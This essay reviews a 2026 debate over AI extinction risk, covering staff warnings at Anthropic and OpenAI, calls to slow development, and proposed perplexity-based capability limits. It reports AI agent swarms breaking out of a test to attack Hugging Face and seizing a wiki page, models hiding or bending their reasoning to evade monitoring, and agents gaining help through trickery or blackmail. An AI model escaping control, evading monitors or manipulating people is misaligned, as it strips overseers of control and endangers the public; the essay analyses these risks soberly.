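Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Coxon as writing that AI's developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He wrote that many executives and senior researchers soften this for the press, but "I hear the same people express fear privately".

Several Anthropic safety researchers publicly supported Coxon. Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees are generally more concerned. Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*), and within days announced that he had left Anthropic too. Such fears are evidently common among Anthropic's safety staff. Their statements are weaker evidence about everyone who builds AI, because worried people are more likely to choose safety work. In the 2023 ESPAI, researchers in companies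 gave the same median chance of an extinction-level outcome as those in universities, though few of the company researchers can have worked at the leading laboratories. An anonymous survey of those laboratories' staff would test Coxon's claim much better.

The charge that leaders soften their views is only partly convincing, because several had said alarming things in public for years. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". NDTV's *Can AI Kill Humans?* reports that after Coxon's post, he told CNN he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. But he also called the chance of things going wrong "not all that high", and said it was more useful to ask which choices lead to good and bad outcomes than to give one number.

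The choices matter, but considering them separately still leaves an overall probability of disaster. If disaster has a 5% chance on a good path and a 45% chance on a bad one, and the two paths are equally likely, the overall chance is 25%. Outsiders can't tell whether Amodei has become more hopeful since 2025 or has found a gentler way to express the same belief.

Coxon's view was more qualified than his post suggested. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would eventually make it skip steps in overseeing its models. He gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving two months before they would have vested, though he still held shares in OpenAI.

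### More than one chance in ten

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, wrote the reply that did most to spread the story. He said that Coxon was correct and that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was doing what it could but still lacked a plan "to solve alignment for superintelligence". Outlook India's *AI Could 'Kill All Humans'?* adds that Hubinger considered the risk from existing models low but worried about later systems that might improve themselves.

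Hubinger's estimate is high even among researchers who take the danger seriously. The median ESPAI respondent in 2023 gave a 5% chance of an extinction-level outcome within a hundred years, while Hubinger gave more than 10% within ten years. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) cites Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20% as evidence that Hubinger's view was not new. Hinton's estimate has no time limit, however, so Hubinger's claim is more urgent even though the numbers are similar.

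Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, joined its board and safety committee the day after Coxon resigned. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Christiano now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Christiano also wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and that most people could then die. In that statement he doesn't estimate how likely people are to build superintelligence without such alignment, which companies and governments can still influence.

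Axios points out that people inside an AI lab may say "10%" to mean they are very uncertain about something unprecedented, and also that nobody would board a plane with a one-in-ten chance of crashing. Both points are fair, but the first is not very reassuring, because passengers would also refuse to board if the engineers said they had no idea whether the plane could fly.

### Those who were not persuaded

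The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* collects the optimists' reasons. They think companies test and monitor AI well enough to prevent it from consistently causing catastrophes. They also note that people averted most predicted disasters, such as the Y2K computer bug, by fixing the problems in time. They argue that even a very strong AI would need humans to build and control things in the physical world, so people could stop the most dangerous attempts.

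The Y2K example partly supports the other side, because programmers knew the deadline and started work before it. The argument about the physical world is stronger, since an AI can't run power stations or chip factories by itself today. But in *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), expects some AI agents to get people's help through bargaining, trickery or blackmail. He also weakens the optimists' first reason by reporting that OpenAI's main method of checking its models, reading the reasoning they write down as they work, is becoming less reliable. He says models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing it down.

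Other critics doubted the warning for different reasons. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist and writer Newport recalled hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that runaway self-improvement was months away. A reporter at Fortune (2026) complained that such posts leave the public anxious and unsure what to do. Some suspected that the warning was meant to bring about regulation that would keep out new competitors, or that it was marketing, since Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public at a valuation of up to $2 trillion.

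Those suspicions apply more to the companies than to Coxon, who gave up his shares. Newport's example is a good reason to distrust confident predictions with short deadlines, but it has little bearing on Hubinger's estimate, because someone who gives a disaster a 10% chance thinks it probably won't happen.

Some people worried about AI did not think solving alignment would be enough. According to CBS News, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project told followers that if the companies succeeded in controlling superintelligence, a tiny number of people would command it, and that this would be the most intense concentration of power in history.

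### Why this warning spread

Lichtenberg counts at least four earlier safety-related departures or mass statements since 2023. Jan Leike made a similar complaint when he left OpenAI in May 2024, and his resignation drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril", and his post drew about one million views. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders, signed a letter asking the American government to help pace AI development.

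His first explanation is that the public had become more hostile to the industry, mainly over data centres and electricity bills. His second is an "availability cascade", a term from the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein for a process in which repeating a belief makes it seem more plausible. A cascade can spread true claims as easily as false ones, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence for or against his being right.

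Lichtenberg is less convincing when he lists Senator Bernie Sanders's bill as part of the political response, because Sanders had announced the planned Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September, five days before Coxon resigned. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, did respond afterwards, calling the risk "scary as hell".

### The companies ask for a slower pace

On 6 September, OpenAI published two posts, both described in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026). In one, OpenAI reported that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of AI agents' effort for every human workday. It acknowledged that it did not yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successors with little human help. In the other, *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough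 to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer". He expected and hoped for voluntary slowdowns until laboratories shared minimum safety standards.

Kahn considers the argument in Pachocki's essay circular because Pachocki's best reason for quickly training smarter models is to defend against other dangerous AI. This is more a conflict between two aims than circular reasoning, and Pachocki says that the need for defence must not become an excuse for recklessness. But he doesn't say how a company should decide when one aim outweighs the other, and a company in a race will usually find a reason to build the defence.

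On 12 September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

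He proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators lasting, employee-level access so they could check whether it follows its own safety practices. Second, companies in democracies would agree on common standards and limits on speed. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. The second might need an antitrust exemption because competitors normally may not agree to hold back a product, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026).

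Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly agreed with Amodei. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Altman as saying that pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI in recent weeks. Altman had already said in late July that developers might need to slow down voluntarily so that society could catch up, according to AFP's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026).

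Amodei still thought that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because nobody would have known what to do with the time. He compared studying alignment in the models of that period to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Andrew Ng had raised a similar objection with his remark about overpopulation on Mars, but Amodei thinks it no longer applies. If he is right on both counts, useful preparation became possible only recently, and the time for it may be short. He hoped that slowing down would gain a year or two.

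In November, Amodei turned the idea into five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026): risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the most advanced AI. He still called a pause infeasible and undesirable. He believed people could build AI safely, and promised Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

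Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with much of this but objects that Amodei never explains why he thinks safe development is possible, or how he would notice if it were not. This is the main gap in Amodei's opening argument, because a promise to stop means little without a stated test for when to stop. Mowshowitz also reports that evaluators are not getting the full access that "employee-like" suggested, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect.

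### Handing over decisions

Most of the autumn's debate was about losing control of AI by accident, but on 25 November 2026 Axios reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, and Altman both said humans should stay in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic responded that it trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

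Amodei told critics it was "absurd" to suggest he favours surrendering human free will, according to Newsweek. He distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car, and said AI should remain subject to democratic processes. Axios stood by its report.

His distinction is clear for a single car but becomes less clear as AI takes on more tasks. A government that let AI draft its budgets, choose its inspectors and advise its judges could lose much of its control without deciding to. The dispute was also about what people should want even if alignment succeeds, a question that surveys of experts have hardly covered.

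### A limit measured in perplexity

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a laboratory would have to show adequate safeguards before going past each one. According to The Next Web, they said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

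Such an agreement needs a measure of ability, and they suggested one from Pachocki called perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Before each word, the model gives every possible next word a probability. (In practice it works with fragments of words.) If it gave the *N* words that actually came the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, where *n* = *N*, then

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*N*).

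If a model gives the four words of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, their product is 1/256 and the perplexity is 4, as if the model had been guessing among four equally likely words each time. A perfect predictor would score 1. Better models score lower, so an agreed limit would set a minimum score that no laboratory may go below without showing its safeguards.

The measure is attractive because it is a single number that doesn't depend on opinions about what counts as intelligent. It also tends to fall fairly smoothly as developers add computing power, so a laboratory could estimate in advance when it would reach the limit. But the measure doesn't directly show how far a model exceeds people at chemistry, hacking or persuasion.

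On 4 December Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published the company's own figures on this measure and offered to work with OpenAI on the problem. He also raised three objections. The first was that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable. Two models can predict text equally well, for instance, even though only one has learned to use a computer and work on a problem for hours.

Kaplan's second objection was that the measure is easy to game. A company could choose test texts that suit it, or report the score of a model that predicts text badly but does dangerous work well. An outside auditor with fresh texts could prevent the first trick more easily than the second.

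His third objection, probably the most serious, was that a limit on perplexity would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for reaching goals. This could make a model more capable without improving its general prediction of text. Pachocki wrote in his September essay that a model with seemingly aligned thoughts can learn to bend them when enough training pushes it to achieve very hard objectives. The limit, which is meant to make AI safer, could therefore encourage the kind of training that worries its inventor.

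Kaplan's objections are to using perplexity as the only measure, not to setting limits. Laboratories could combine perplexity with tests of particular abilities, though each test adds something to argue about.

### Whether anyone has a plan

By December, the heads of the leading American AI companies had all warned of the danger, and Anthropic and OpenAI also have researchers studying it through experiments. A tested plan would have to specify what the company will do at each stage and who can make it stop, and give evidence that the methods work on systems able to deceive their supervisors. Neither company has shown that it has such a plan for superintelligence, and Hubinger said outright that Anthropic does not.

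The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, in which outside experts grade AI companies, reached a similar verdict earlier. Its December 2025 edition graded eight companies on risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. The best overall grade was a C+. No company received more than a D for existential safety, which includes whether the company has a credible strategy for controlling AI at or above human level.

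The institute that designs the index also campaigns against building superintelligence, so companies have some reason to be wary of the grades. Google DeepMind complained that an earlier edition left out some of the company's safety work. Companies may also get better grades by writing well, because the grades are based largely on published documents. But the low grades on whether companies have a plan match what Anthropic's own head of alignment science said nine months later, so bias is a poor explanation for them.

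The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by more than 100 experts under Yoshua Bengio and published in February, is a more neutral source. It found that 12 companies had published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but that most efforts to manage AI risks were still voluntary. By June, Anthropic had asked for binding rules. *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, published in The Decoder, describes the company's proposal to require outside testing of the most capable models and to let a government agency block or withdraw them.

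OpenAI has published a blueprint on superintelligence and held an event to explain why it thinks the public debate should begin now. Pachocki's essay is more specific about the technical problem. The company intends to build an automated AI researcher and work with it on alignment, while keeping people involved. Like I. J. Good, OpenAI is counting on AI to help people control AI. Its plan is better than his if it starts with weaker systems whose work people can check, but it gets harder to defend as the systems become too capable for anyone to check. Pachocki reports that monitoring is already becoming less reliable.

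Companies can test parts of a plan for superintelligence before superintelligence exists, though they can't fully test the plan. They could secretly train a model to misbehave and see whether evaluators notice, or rehearse stopping a large training run. The Hugging Face attack was an unplanned test of this kind for OpenAI. Kahn reports that the company paused some training afterwards, and that it tightened internal security when early evidence suggested its next model would be unusually good at hacking. He also reports that another swarm of OpenAI agents had taken over a page on a German wiki, and that the company had not disclosed the incident.
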